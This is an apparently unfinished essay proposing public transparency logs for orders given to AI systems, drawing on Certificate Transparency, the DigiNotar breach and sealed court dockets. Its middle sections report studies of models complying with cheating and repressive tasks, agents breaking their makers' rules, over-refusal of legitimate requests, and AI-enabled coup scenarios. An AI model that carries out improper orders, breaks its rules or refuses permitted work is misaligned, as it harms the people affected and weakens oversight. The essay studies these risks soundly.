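# Public Transparency Logs of Authorizations Given to Powerful AI Systems

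## What is a public authorization log, and what problem would it address?

A public authorization log is an append-only record, which anyone can inspect, of the authorizations (orders and permissions) that people give to an AI system. "Append-only" means that people can add entries but cannot change or delete them. IT-Planungsrat's *Glossar für APIs in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (2026), a glossary from the council that coordinates public-sector IT in Germany, applies this rule even to the record's operator. Each entry would hold one authorization, with its issuer, its scope and the period it covers. The log is meant to expose orders that pass every technical check but that nobody should have given. The idea borrows from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, and from the dockets in which courts list their cases and orders. For AI it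 remains a proposal, and nobody appears to run such a log for a powerful AI system.

In a hypothetical case, an official in an interior ministry uses a genuine signing key, the digital counterpart of an official stamp, to order an AI system to search the phone records of 40 journalists. No judge has approved the search, and no criminal investigation requires it. The software that guards the AI system confirms that the order's signature is valid and lets the order through, and the AI system runs the search. The order is improper, even though every component has worked as its designers intended.

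### What a valid signature proves

The check relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash whether the document is one line or a thousand pages long. The same document always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit of a phone number in it gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same hash, so people treat a hash as a document's fingerprint.

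A signing key is a very large secret number. It has a partner, the public key, which the holder can give to everyone, because working back from the public key to the secret one is impractical. To sign the order, the official's computer hashes the text and then combines the hash with the secret key. The result is the digital signature. If *m* is the order, *H(m)* its hash, *sk* the secret key and *pk* the public key, then:

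signature = Sign(*sk*, *H(m)*)

Verify(*pk*, *H(m)*, signature) = valid or invalid

The second line performs the whole check, using only a public key, a hash and a signature. A "valid" result means that someone used the secret key matching this public key and that the text has not changed since. The check does not cover who used the key, the official's job description, the reason for the search or the law on phone records. Valid-key misuse occurs when an improper order passes the signature check because the key is genuine, whoever is using it.

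This can happen in three ways, any of which could explain the ministry order. The first is that a thief copied the key. In that case, the real official would want to help the investigators. An official who saw a list of recent orders would spot one they never gave, and the ministry could cancel the key.

The official may instead be an insider exceeding their role, for example by using a key the ministry issued for checking passport applications to search phone records. Software can stop some of this if someone has written each role's limits into it, but only as precisely as those limits are defined. An official who is allowed to search phone records in leak inquiries can call almost any investigation a leak inquiry.

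The hardest case is a rightful holder of authority who gives an unlawful order. Suppose an official has the power to order phone searches and orders one to find out who has been talking to the press. The key, person and role all match. The order is unlawful because of its purpose and facts that appear nowhere in its text, and lawyers may argue about those for years. In the United States, according to Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders*, even a public servant's belief that an order is unlawful does not settle the matter. The decision ultimately belongs to bodies such as the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, or a military court. A log could not settle the matter either, but it could show the order to people able to bring the question to such a body.

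### Why obedient AI makes this matter more

Officials misused their powers long before AI, but carrying out an order like this one used to require other people. Someone had to pull the records, and someone had to match numbers to names. A supervisor or a lawyer might have seen the file. Any of them could have refused, stalled or called a reporter.

The loss of that check is central to *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought. The report argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has limited leaders throughout history. A leader who could replace those people with AI systems loyal to one person would no longer need their consent. Forethought expects strong pressure to make government AI follow the law, so it does not think this will happen by default. But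 it worries that leaders will resist that pressure, most strongly in emergencies, when scrutiny is weakest. It also doubts that anyone can easily specify what an AI system should do when, for example, two branches of government disagree about what is legal.

The 2025 report concerns AI that surpasses top human experts, and the worst case it considers is a coup. The ministry case does not require AI that advanced. Governments already buy the leading commercial models. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* lists US federal purchasing agreements from August 2025 for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and Pentagon agreements with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each.

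Refusal by subordinates has also served as a safeguard in practice. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) adds the example of people who carry out an order and later disclose it. The My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib became public because employees and officers spoke up. An AI system built to protect government secrets would, by default, tell nobody, and it might carry out the order before a court could intervene. A log would serve part of the whistleblower's function by revealing the order to someone outside the chain of command.

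Evidence on how obedient AI systems are in practice is uneven and quickly becomes outdated. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes experiments in which participants wrote instructions for a die-rolling game, where higher reported rolls earned more money, and for a game about declaring income to the tax office. Other people and AI models then carried out the instructions. When told outright to cheat, human agents complied 42% of the time in the first game and 26% in the second, even though they stood to earn a bonus for following instructions. GPT-4 complied 93% and 61% of the time. Explicit prohibitions helped but usually did not eliminate the problem, according to the abstract of the underlying *Nature* paper, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). GPT-4 is now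 several generations old and the stakes were a few coins, so these results don't measure how current systems behave.

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval*, a test closer to the ministry case, put 138 scenarios to five leading models in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every openly authoritarian request, while Grok 4 went along with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. But when Hall presented the requests as routine programming jobs, in codebases whose repressive purpose was obvious, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning the database's purpose. The ministry's order could look just as routine if it gave only 40 phone numbers and a date range, without mentioning journalists.

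Newer models vary widely in how often they break their makers' rules. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a 2026 study of 16 models working as agents, found that all of them sometimes did things their makers forbid, at rates from 2% for Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3. A ministry that wants a compliant system can presumably choose one.

AI systems also refuse requests they should help with. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority, or subject to justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In most cases they engaged with the reasons against the rule but still declined. It would therefore be unwise to judge whether an order was proper by whether an AI system complied with it.

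### Preventing misuse and exposing it

Most proposals in this area try to stop an improper order from taking effect. One is law-following AI, which Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* defines as agents that refuse illegal orders and refuse to carry out lawful orders by illegal means. In another, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) wants the US Congress to approve each AI system before the executive branch deploys it in functions that invite abuse, such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence. O'Keefe gives the example of a system that searches government and purchased data for possible crimes. A malicious government could use it to investigate political opponents and ignore its allies, and the victims would struggle to prove selective prosecution in court.

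A log would make it more likely that somebody outside the ministry finds out about the search, and an official who expects that may decide not to order it. If the official gave the order anyway, the log alone would not stop the search, and the ministry would still have the journalists' records. O'Keefe considers approval in advance at least as important as review afterwards because AI acts so fast and at such scale, and in the journalists' case that is clearly right.

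Still, a log has an advantage over training models to refuse suspicious government work. Hall sets out the case against such training, which is that the same request may be legitimate administration or repression, depending on context the model cannot see, and that private companies should not overrule elected governments. A log avoids both objections because it only makes the order visible and leaves the judgment to people.

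### Who can read the log

How much a log exposes depends on who can read it and whether its keeper can secretly edit it. An organisation keeps an internal audit log for its own use. One careful example is Logius' *Authorization Decision Log*, a Dutch government standard that requires records detailed enough to reconstruct the inputs to a past decision and rerun it to verify the outcome. This helps find faults, but rerunning the ministry's order under the same rules would again return "permitted". The ministry also holds the log, and if it is an ordinary one, an administrator with enough access could delete the entry.

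A restricted log closes that second gap. Cryptography makes tampering evident, and named overseers outside the operating organisation can read the log. Germany is planning something close to this for its government software interfaces, though not for AI. Under IT-Planungsrat's *Zielarchitektur föderale API-Autorisierungsinfrastruktur* (2026), the log would record central administrative acts, including every creation, change and deletion of an access rule. External auditors could read all of it and verify its integrity without trusting the operator. Nobody could remove entries, so an abusive change to someone's permissions would remain provable permanently. The design document presents this as a deliberate choice.

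*Trust in Protocols, Not Institutions* (Lane, 2026) traces the design to the premise that public bodies, including German ones, have broken the law before, through insiders or because a legal grey area was tempting. The central log would hold no personal data; details that identify people would stay in protected local logs. The system is not yet running. According to IT-Planungsrat (2026), the council's decision starts a pilot, and a basic version of the log is planned for a later stage.

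A public authorization log would have the same protection against tampering, but anyone could read it. The journalists' lawyers could search it, and so could a rival party or a student. The obvious drawback is that the targets of legitimate investigations and foreign intelligence services could read it too.

Whether named overseers are enough, without public access, depends on who appoints them. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that every institution now positioned to test frontier models for hidden loyalties sits inside the US executive branch, which may want models that favour it, and proposes an evaluator answerable to Congress. The argument is about testing models, but it applies to logs with little change. If the only people who can read the ministry's log work for the minister, no one may ever object to the entry about the journalists.

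### What the existing proposals ask for

In a 2025 report, Forethought recommends that AI developers disclose who is using their systems, for what, and with how much computing power. It considers full publication ideal for preventing a small group from seizing power. Where national security, the risk of misuse or trade secrets rule that out, the information should go to several trusted actors: a significant number of the developer's employees, executive officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. For high-stakes uses, including military ones, the public would get redacted versions.

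An appendix to Forethought's report deals with powerful capabilities that a developer keeps exclusive. If trusted actors cannot use such a capability, they should at least be able to monitor its use, so Forethought wants the logs and transcripts saved and shared with several of them. A restricted log would have the same kind of readers. The report relies on auditors with deep access to check that the information is accurate and the redactions are fair. A full restricted log would also provide cryptographic proof that nobody had altered the entries.

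The 2026 policy list contains more specific proposals for government: comprehensive logging of its AI use, designation of those logs as federal records, and automated flagging of suspicious AI behaviour to oversight bodies. These bodies would ideally resemble congressional committees or the US court that reviews foreign intelligence surveillance in secret. The proposals are needed partly because AI companies are badly placed to monitor government use, since government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. Federal-record status would make it unlawful for an agency to discard the logs at will, so they would amount to an internal audit log with legal protection. Flagging would also give a restricted group of readers access to whatever the software picks out. Forethought also encourages civil society groups to file freedom-of-information requests for usage logs, so some entries might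 reach the public, though late and redacted.

Other proposals would keep reporting within the government or the AI company. O'Keefe and colleagues raise, as a research question, whether government AI could send real-time updates to designated congressional committees. *A red line and oversight framework for government AI* proposes that a seven-person body of senior staff at an AI company review its government contracts and write yearly internal reports. None of these proposals includes a log that anyone can read and check. Forethought's redacted disclosures come closest, but members of the public would have to trust the editor about what the original said.

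## How does Certificate Transparency expose a misused signing key?

Website certificates already have public logs that anyone can read and check. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular website, such as google.com. When someone opens their bank's site, the site sends its certificate, and the browser checks the authority's signature much as the software in the ministry example checked the official's. If the signature is valid and the authority is on the browser's trusted list, the browser sets up an encrypted connection and shows no warning.

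In general, any authority on that list can sign a certificate for any website. A company in the Netherlands can vouch for google.com even if Google has never dealt with it. Every website therefore depends on every authority, including the one with the worst security.

### The DigiNotar break-in

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites and for the Dutch government. On 17 June 2011 an intruder broke into its outer web servers. Two weeks later the intruder reached the machines that issued certificates, and on 10 July produced the first false one. Investigators from the security company Fox-IT eventually identified 531 false certificates and warned that their list was incomplete (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, *Black Tulip*, 2012). An earlier list, in Prins's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (2011), includes certificates in the names of Google, Skype,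 Facebook, Twitter, the Tor anonymity network, the CIA and Mossad.

The intruder could use DigiNotar's signing keys without copying them. DigiNotar kept its keys in a hardware security module, a sealed device that signs data on request without releasing the key. Employees switched the keys on with smartcards. Some keys were evidently on during the break-in, because DigiNotar's system was using them to sign routine lists of cancelled certificates. While a key was on, an intruder who controlled the server could get the module to sign other things too.

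An outsider misused a valid signing key, so the resulting signatures were genuine. The false google.com certificate therefore passed the signature check, which does not test whether Google had requested the certificate.

Someone then used one of the google.com certificates to impersonate Google to people in Iran. The traffic rose sharply on 4 August and continued until DigiNotar cancelled the certificate on the evening of 29 August. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected network addresses, 95% of them in Iran, though this is only a rough guide to the number of people. They could count them because browsers at the time checked with the issuing authority whether it had cancelled a certificate. DigiNotar's server had no record of this one, and it normally returned "good" for unknown certificates.

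By then DigiNotar had known about the intruder for weeks. A routine check on 19 July turned up 128 false certificates. Staff cancelled those and found more over the following days, including one for google.com, and by the end of July the company thought it had contained the problem. But the certificate in use in Iran did not appear in its records. The intruder who misused the signing keys also controlled the servers that held the logs and had tampered with them, so Fox-IT could not treat a clean log as evidence that nothing had happened.

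Luck played a large part in the discovery. In late August, about 48 days after the intruder made the certificate, a user in Iran posted on a Google forum that Chrome had warned them about it. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's own sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Most websites had no such protection. Software makers then stopped trusting anything DigiNotar had issued, which left the certificate business finished "for all intents and purposes", according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September.

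### Checking a log without trusting its operator

Certificate Transparency gives outsiders a record that the authority cannot edit. RFC 6962, the 2013 technical standard for the original system, builds this record on a Merkle tree, which condenses a long list into a single hash that changes if anyone later alters the list.

Take a log with four certificates, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The log operator hashes each of them:

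*A* = *H(a)*, *B* = *H(b)*, *C* = *H(c)*, *D* = *H(d)*

Then the operator joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, and does the same with the results:

*AB* = *H(A, B)*, *CD* = *H(C, D)*

*R₄* = *H(AB, CD)*

```
              R₄
            /    \
         AB        CD
        /  \      /  \
       A    B    C    D
       |    |    |    |
       a    b    c    d
```

The hash at the top, *R₄*, is the root. It depends on every character of every certificate, and on their order. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed summary is a checkpoint. (Real logs also put one marker in front of a certificate and a different one in front of a pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a certificate.)

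Suppose a bank wants to check that its certificate *c* is in the log. It can use an inclusion proof, which requires only two hashes from the operator, *D* and *AB*, instead of downloading all four certificates and rebuilding the tree. The bank hashes its own certificate to get *C*, combines *C* with *D* to get *CD*, and then combines *AB* with *CD*. If the result equals the *R₄* in the checkpoint, *c* is in the log. An operator who had left *c* out would have to find two other hashes that lead to the same root, which is as impractical as forging a document's fingerprint.

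Now the log grows from four entries to eight, with *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* on the right. The operator builds a tree over the new four in the same way. Call its root *N*. The root of the whole log is then:

*R₈* = *H(R₄, N)*

Somebody who kept the old checkpoint already has *R₄*. To show that the first four entries are unchanged, the operator supplies a consistency proof, which here is one extra hash, *N*. The checker combines *R₄* with *N* and compares the result with *R₈*. If the operator had replaced *b*, the left half of the new tree would have a different root, and no value of *N* would combine with the old *R₄* to give *R₈*.

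Proving growth from four entries to eight takes only one hash because both numbers are powers of two. Proving growth from six entries to eight takes three: *R₄*, the hash of the pair (*e*, *f*) and the hash of the pair (*g*, *h*). The checker uses the first two to rebuild the old root, and all three to rebuild the new one.

The proofs stay short because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it. An inclusion proof needs about log₂(*n*) hashes for *n* entries, so doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. A log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes per proof, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured 448-byte proofs in a prototype log of AI agents' actions with 10,000 entries. That is 14 hashes, as the formula predicts. The largest certificate logs hold more than two billion entries, and their proofs are about a kilobyte.

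### The path of a certificate

A website owner applies to an authority for a certificate, and the authority checks that the applicant controls the site's name. It then prepares a precertificate, a draft that has the same contents as the final certificate but that browsers will not accept. The authority logs this draft first because the final certificate normally has to contain proof of logging.

The authority sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log returns a receipt, called a signed certificate timestamp. In the original design, the receipt is a signed promise to add the precertificate to the log within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. The authority puts the receipts into the certificate, signs it and delivers it to the website.

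A visitor's browser then verifies the authority's signature, as browsers did in 2011, and also the signatures on the receipts, often two or more from different logs. It does not normally contact the logs, because that would slow every connection and reveal to the log operators which sites people visit.

A monitor downloads new log entries and picks out the relevant ones, such as every certificate for google.com. Google can run its own monitor, as can a company that sells alerts to smaller sites. According to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency*, site operators can see certificates issued for their domains and check for unauthorised ones, while browser makers can check that an authority keeps to its stated practices.

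Under this system, DigiNotar's intruder would have needed log receipts for the google.com certificate to avoid an error in browsers that required them. Obtaining receipts would have placed the certificate in public logs by about 11 July, more than three weeks before the interception increased sharply, and Google could have seen that it came from an authority Google did not use. The intruder could not have hidden the certificate by editing DigiNotar's files, because the log operators would have had their own copy. A faster intruder could still have done harm during the first day.

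### Why authorities log

Authorities have little reason of their own to publish every certificate they sign. Some customers of DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, used to ask it to keep certificates out of the logs because the names in the certificates revealed unannounced brands or details of internal networks (DigiCert, 2026).

Authorities log certificates because browsers refuse those without receipts; the logs themselves cannot force authorities to participate. Chrome requires receipts for every publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018, and began enforcing this in July 2018. A US government notice, *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, warned federal agencies that people visiting internal sites without receipts would see connection errors. An authority that declined to log would soon lose its business, because a certificate that produces an error page is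 of little use to customers.

Until recently, an authority could issue an unlogged certificate if the customer accepted browser errors, and the certificate would still work in software that does not require receipts. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), dated 5 February, requires authorities, from 15 June 2026, to log every precertificate in at least one recognised log before issuing the corresponding certificate. Previously the policy only recommended this. It still only recommends logging the final certificate as well, although DigiCert's notice to customers describes both as compulsory. DigiCert removed its opt-out on 1 June and now directs customers who want secrecy to private certificates, which browsers do not trust by default.

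Chrome can remove an authority that breaks the rule from its list of trusted authorities. Losing browsers' trust is likely to put an authority out of business, as it did DigiNotar. But an authority can still, cryptographically, sign a certificate without logging it, and the policy would not deter an intruder who had broken into the authority. The receipts protect people whose software checks for them, and the rule gives honest authorities a reason to log the rest. If an unlogged certificate is found, the authority's signature on it is strong evidence against the authority.

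### Two histories from one log

If a log operator deletes an entry, anyone with an older checkpoint could notice. A dishonest operator can instead hide the entry by keeping two versions of the log, which is called a split view. Suppose *c* is a false google.com certificate. The operator builds one tree from *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and another from *a*, *b*, *x*, *d*, where *x* is harmless. The victims get a checkpoint for the first tree, and Google's monitor gets a checkpoint for the second. Google never sees *c*, even though both trees are well formed and every proof works against its own checkpoint.

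Anyone who held both checkpoints could prove the fraud, because the same operator would have signed two different roots for the same four entries. However, it is difficult for one person to obtain both checkpoints.

A witness solves this by countersigning checkpoints. It stores the last checkpoint it countersigned for each log, and countersigns a new one only if a consistency proof connects the two. Once the witness has countersigned the tree containing *x*, it will not countersign the tree containing *c*, or any larger tree that grew from it, because no valid proof can connect them. If browsers and monitors accept only countersigned checkpoints, they must all see the same history. Countersigning takes little work because the witness does not need to read or evaluate the certificates. The witness could collude with the operator, so a careful design requires countersignatures from several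 independent witnesses.

Today's browsers mostly don't use witnesses, because they check receipts and never see a checkpoint. Chrome used to require one receipt from a log run by Google, which protected Chrome users as long as they trusted Google. Hardenize's *Chrome removes one Google log requirement from CT policy* describes the replacement. Since March 2021, Chrome has audited receipts to check whether the logs published the certificates they had promised to. Submitting test certificates isn't enough to check this, because a malicious operator can publish all of them and still hide a certificate that isn't a test.

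Google also runs a program that checks that certificates appear in the logs on time, that each tree is consistent with earlier versions and that logs are available 99% of the time (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). Chrome's security engineers take turns handling the alerts and aim to respond within 24 hours. This works reasonably well, but it makes one company the main check on log operators.

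### Static logs and running costs

Logs built to the 2013 standard have become hard to run as the number of certificates has grown. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, now issues more in a day than existed in total in 2013. Let's Encrypt split its log into six-month pieces, but the database for each piece still took up 7 to 10 terabytes, and the annual cloud bill was approaching seven figures. Readers who tried to download a whole log sometimes overloaded it, and the limits that operators imposed in response slowed down the monitors that the log was meant to serve.

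The merge delay, which is the gap between a log issuing a receipt and adding the entry, also caused trouble. A log that takes longer than 24 hours has broken a signed promise, and browser makers can stop trusting it. Aas reports that several important logs have missed this deadline.

Static logs, which the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda proposed in 2023, deal with both problems. The operator stores the tree as ordinary files of 256 hashes or certificates each, which any web server can deliver without a database. The log holds each new certificate briefly, then adds it to the tree in a batch with others. It returns the receipt only after that, so the receipt confirms that the certificate is already in the tree.

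Chrome began accepting receipts from static logs in March 2025, but it still allows them a merge delay of up to one minute. DeBlasio (2025) explained in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* that a log could give an entry its position before publishing it, and that copies take a little time to spread. At first each certificate also needed a receipt from an older log as a fallback. By November 2025 enough operators had switched that DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping this condition. Let's Encrypt planned to make its older logs read-only that month and shut them down at the end of February 2026.

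An overload in August 2026 tested the new design. *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026) describes about 30 minutes in which a static log called Tuscolo rejected most submissions. But the log lost none of the certificates it had accepted and added them all within 60 seconds. An RFC 6962 log under similar strain might have kept issuing receipts for certificates it could not add on time. Rejecting submissions is much safer, because a certificate authority can submit to another log.

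*Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025) reports Valsorda's estimate that Tuscolo costs about $10,000 a year to run, about a hundredth of what Let's Encrypt was paying. The new design doesn't account for the whole saving, because the operators, hardware and traffic also differ, but a small organisation could afford to run a log at the lower figure. One small independent operator has already joined, though most of the world's certificates still go into logs run by five organisations: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo.

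Compulsory logging also makes websites depend on the logs. An authority that cannot get enough receipts cannot issue usable certificates, so a wide failure of the logs would stop websites from renewing theirs. Ristić knows of no global outage from this cause, but he calls the dependence "terrifying" and asks whether anyone is ready to defend the logs against a deliberate attack. He also expects the number of log entries to at least double, because by March 2029 no certificate may last longer than 47 days.

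### Merkle Tree Certificates

Quantum computers are forcing a larger redesign. A powerful enough one could forge the signatures that certificates now use, and the replacements are much longer. A common signature today takes 64 bytes, while one from ML-DSA-44, a leading quantum-resistant method, takes 2,420. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Merkle Tree Certificates* that an authority's signature and two receipts would together add 7,260 bytes to a connection. The logs would also grow, since they store keys and signatures for every certificate.

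At present, an authority signs a certificate and separately arranges for logs to record it. Merkle Tree Certificates make logging part of issuing. Each authority keeps its own log and certifies a website by adding an entry. It then signs the tree, vouching for every entry in it, so it can't later disown one. Other organisations, called cosigners, check that entries have only been added to the log and add their own signatures. They act as witnesses, and some also keep a full copy for monitors to read. The website's certificate consists of the entry, an inclusion proof and the signatures on the tree.

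In a lighter version, the browser receives the roots of recent trees in background updates. A website can then send its entry and an inclusion proof without signatures from the authority or cosigners, because the browser already holds a trusted root.

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) claims that nobody will be able to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree. This holds for certificates that browsers will accept, provided the cosigners do their job. An authority acting alone could still add an entry to a tree that it showed only to its victim. Chrome's test rules prevent this. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, says that a certificate carrying signatures needs at least two, one from the authority and one from a recognised cosigner that mirrors the log. For the lighter version of the certificate, Google's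 servers check that a mirror has copied the log before browsers trust its roots. Apple has also committed to the new certificates, with a three-cosignature rule, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*.

Operators of the new logs may drop entries for certificates that expired long ago, and Chrome's test rules require only 14 days of availability after expiry. This does little harm on the web because up-to-date browsers don't trust expired certificates. A log meant to hold officials to account would need to keep its entries far longer.

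None of this is in general use yet. IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)*, the page of the internet standards group responsible for the design, lists version 08, from 1 November 2026, as the newest draft. Chrome and Cloudflare have been running an experiment on real internet traffic, with an ordinary certificate backing each new one. Transparency.dev notes that the experiment was designed without outside witnesses or mirrors. Google plans to add established log operators in the first quarter of 2027 and to finalise its requirements for additional certificate authorities in time for a third phase later that year.

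The certificate authorities are preparing on a similar schedule. Let's Encrypt plans to open a test service in late 2026 and a production service in 2027, and Let's Encrypt (2026) has since announced a contract worth more than €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to pay for the work. Cloudflare has not been a public certificate authority until now, but it announced in *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) that it is building one for this purpose.

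### What the logs leave to people

A log accepts a false certificate as readily as a true one. If DigiNotar's intruder had submitted the google.com certificate, the log's software would have verified the recognised authority's signature and returned a receipt. Browsers would then have accepted the certificate until somebody noticed it and had it revoked. A Merkle tree can prove only that an entry is in the log and has not been altered. Merkle Tree Certificates do not change this. An intruder who controls an authority can add a false entry to its log, and the cosigners will countersign it, because they check only that the log has added new entries without changing old ones.

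The log does not mark false entries. To spot one, a monitor needs to know which certificates the website's owner asked for, and that information is usually in the owner's files. Large companies keep such lists and compare them with the logs automatically. An owner who isn't watching the logs gets no benefit from the entry, and even a well-equipped owner can be slow to notice false entries. For example, one authority issued twelve unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 over eighteen months. Among the 531 certificates that Fox-IT listed at DigiNotar, 38 were for google.com or its subdomains. A log would have displayed all 38, but someone at Google would still have had to notice that the company had ordered none of them.

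## What do court dockets show about publishing official orders?

Everyone who visits a website receives its certificate, so publishing it rarely does any harm. Official orders can be much harder to publish. When police get permission to read a suspect's email, they need to keep that from the suspect, at least for a while. Courts can partly solve this problem by keeping the text of an order secret while letting the public see that the order exists, although they have often failed to do so.

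### What a docket contains

A docket is a court clerk's list of everything that happens in a case. Every case has a number, and each filing or order in it gets its own number, date and short description. The list is normally public. If a judge seals a document, the public cannot read it, but its entry can stay on the docket. Outsiders then know the document exists and can ask the judge to release it.

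Houston's federal court recorded search warrants and surveillance orders in a cloth-bound volume called the Green Book. Staff wrote each entry by hand under its own case number and put the sealed orders in manila envelopes, according to *In Re Sealing & Non-Disclosure of Pen/Trap/2703(D) Orders* (2008), an opinion by Stephen Smith, one of the court's magistrate judges. A bound book makes a fairly good append-only record because it is hard to remove a page or insert an entry without leaving a trace.

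The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington publishes a list of some of its sealed cases. The *List of Docket Numbers* for the second half of 2022 includes prosecutors' requests for account records and for devices that log the numbers a phone dials. Number 00121, for example, is a sealed application from 12 July for records on 44 accounts in an investigation of suspected tax fraud. The entry does not name the account holders.

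If the interior ministry in the earlier example had to apply to a court that published a list like this, the public would see a request for the records of 40 phone numbers, perhaps in a leak inquiry, but wouldn't learn that the numbers belonged to journalists. An entry for 40 might still prompt questions, because most applications on the Washington list that summer covered one to three accounts.

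### What the numbers reveal

Because clerks number cases in order, readers can spot missing ones. The Washington list jumps from 00126 to 00129 without explanation. The missing numbers may belong to cases outside the list, which covers only certain types of application from one prosecutor's office, but an outsider can ask the clerk what 00127 and 00128 were. Numbers 00171 and 00172 both have a filing date of 9 September 2022, but staff did not enter them until February and May 2023, so anyone checking in January would have found those numbers missing too.

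An order that never reached the clerk leaves no gap in the docket's numbering, because the clerk never gave it a number. A deleted entry also leaves no gap if the clerk reuses its number. Unlike a Merkle tree, an ordinary docket gives outsiders no way to prove that someone has changed an old entry.

One case number can also cover several orders. In 2019, at CNN's request, the federal court in Washington, D.C. published lists of sealed cases from special counsel Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Howell (2019), in *In re Request to Make Public List of Investigative Matters*, released 21 case numbers for orders to log calls and messages, but noted that the court had issued 49 such orders, counting extensions. A log of authorizations could avoid this undercount by giving every extension its own entry.

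The lists also made it possible to check Mueller's figures against the court's separate records. Mueller had reported almost 50 orders of this kind and nearly 500 search warrants, and the court listed 49 orders and 499 warrant cases. The figures matched less closely for another type of order, which covered communications records. Mueller reported more than 230 of these, while the court listed 179 case numbers, perhaps because some cases contained several orders.

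### Why courts seal surveillance orders

A suspect who learns of a surveillance order can switch phones, destroy evidence, flee or threaten a witness. US law lets a judge forbid a phone or internet company from telling its customer about an order for stored data if there is reason to believe disclosure would have such consequences. Smith (2012), in *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered*, sharply criticizes how courts use seals but accepts that some temporary secrecy is reasonable and necessary.

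Seals also protect people who turn out to have done nothing wrong. Publishing their names would tell neighbours and employers that the police once suspected them. Removing names takes work and is easy to get wrong. Even when an entry has no names, suspects may recognise themselves if theirs is the district's only large investigation into a rare offence.

The need for secrecy can outlast a case, because early disclosure might damage a related investigation. The federal appeals court opinion *In the Matter of the Application of Jason Leopold* (Garland, 2020) notes that even the journalists seeking surveillance records did not dispute this. They were also content to let the government largely decide, in good faith, when an investigation had really closed.

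### Seals that nobody lifts

Smith objects to surveillance orders staying sealed after the investigation ends. Judges usually sealed them "until further order of the court", with no end date. Someone then had to return to the case to lift the seal, and hardly anyone had a reason to. Between 1995 and 2007, Houston's magistrate judges issued 3,886 surveillance orders with open-ended seals. In 2008, all but about eight of them (99.8%) were still sealed.

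Appeals did not correct this. The target of an order has the strongest reason to challenge it but doesn't know about it, and may never find out unless prosecutors bring charges. The phone company knows, but its privacy is not at stake and the government covers most of its costs. Prosecutors can appeal when a judge refuses an order, but losing could set a precedent that binds every judge in the region. Waiting is safer for them, because one magistrate's refusal doesn't bind any other judge and a different judge will soon be on duty. Until 2010, according to Smith, no federal appeals court had ruled on what police must show before tracking a mobile phone.

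No one knew how many secret orders there were, either. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, found 15,177 sealed cases among those assigned to magistrate judges in 2006, but it counted only cases where the public could see nothing beyond a number. Smith also wanted to include cases with a visible entry but a sealed order, so his staff checked the electronic dockets of three districts. Sealed orders made up 40% to 47% of magistrate cases there. He applied the lowest figure to the whole country, added cases missing from the electronic system and those on a separate docket, and estimated that there were about 50,000 sealed orders.

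About 60% of the sealed magistrate cases in Houston concerned electronic surveillance. On that basis, Smith estimated that federal magistrates issued more than 30,000 secret surveillance orders in 2006, over thirty times the yearly caseload of the secret foreign intelligence surveillance court. He calls his figures tentative. They draw on a small sample of three districts, and the 60% comes from a single courthouse. Still, Smith is a federal judge and should not have had to estimate how many of these orders his own courts issued.

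Smith also suspects that police tracked far more law-abiding people than criminals. When the Justice Department had to list prosecutions in which police had tracked a phone without first showing probable cause, it found 255 over about seven years, while judges had issued thousands of orders allowing this tracking. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because several orders can concern one suspect and guilty people often escape prosecution.

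### A cover sheet for each secret order

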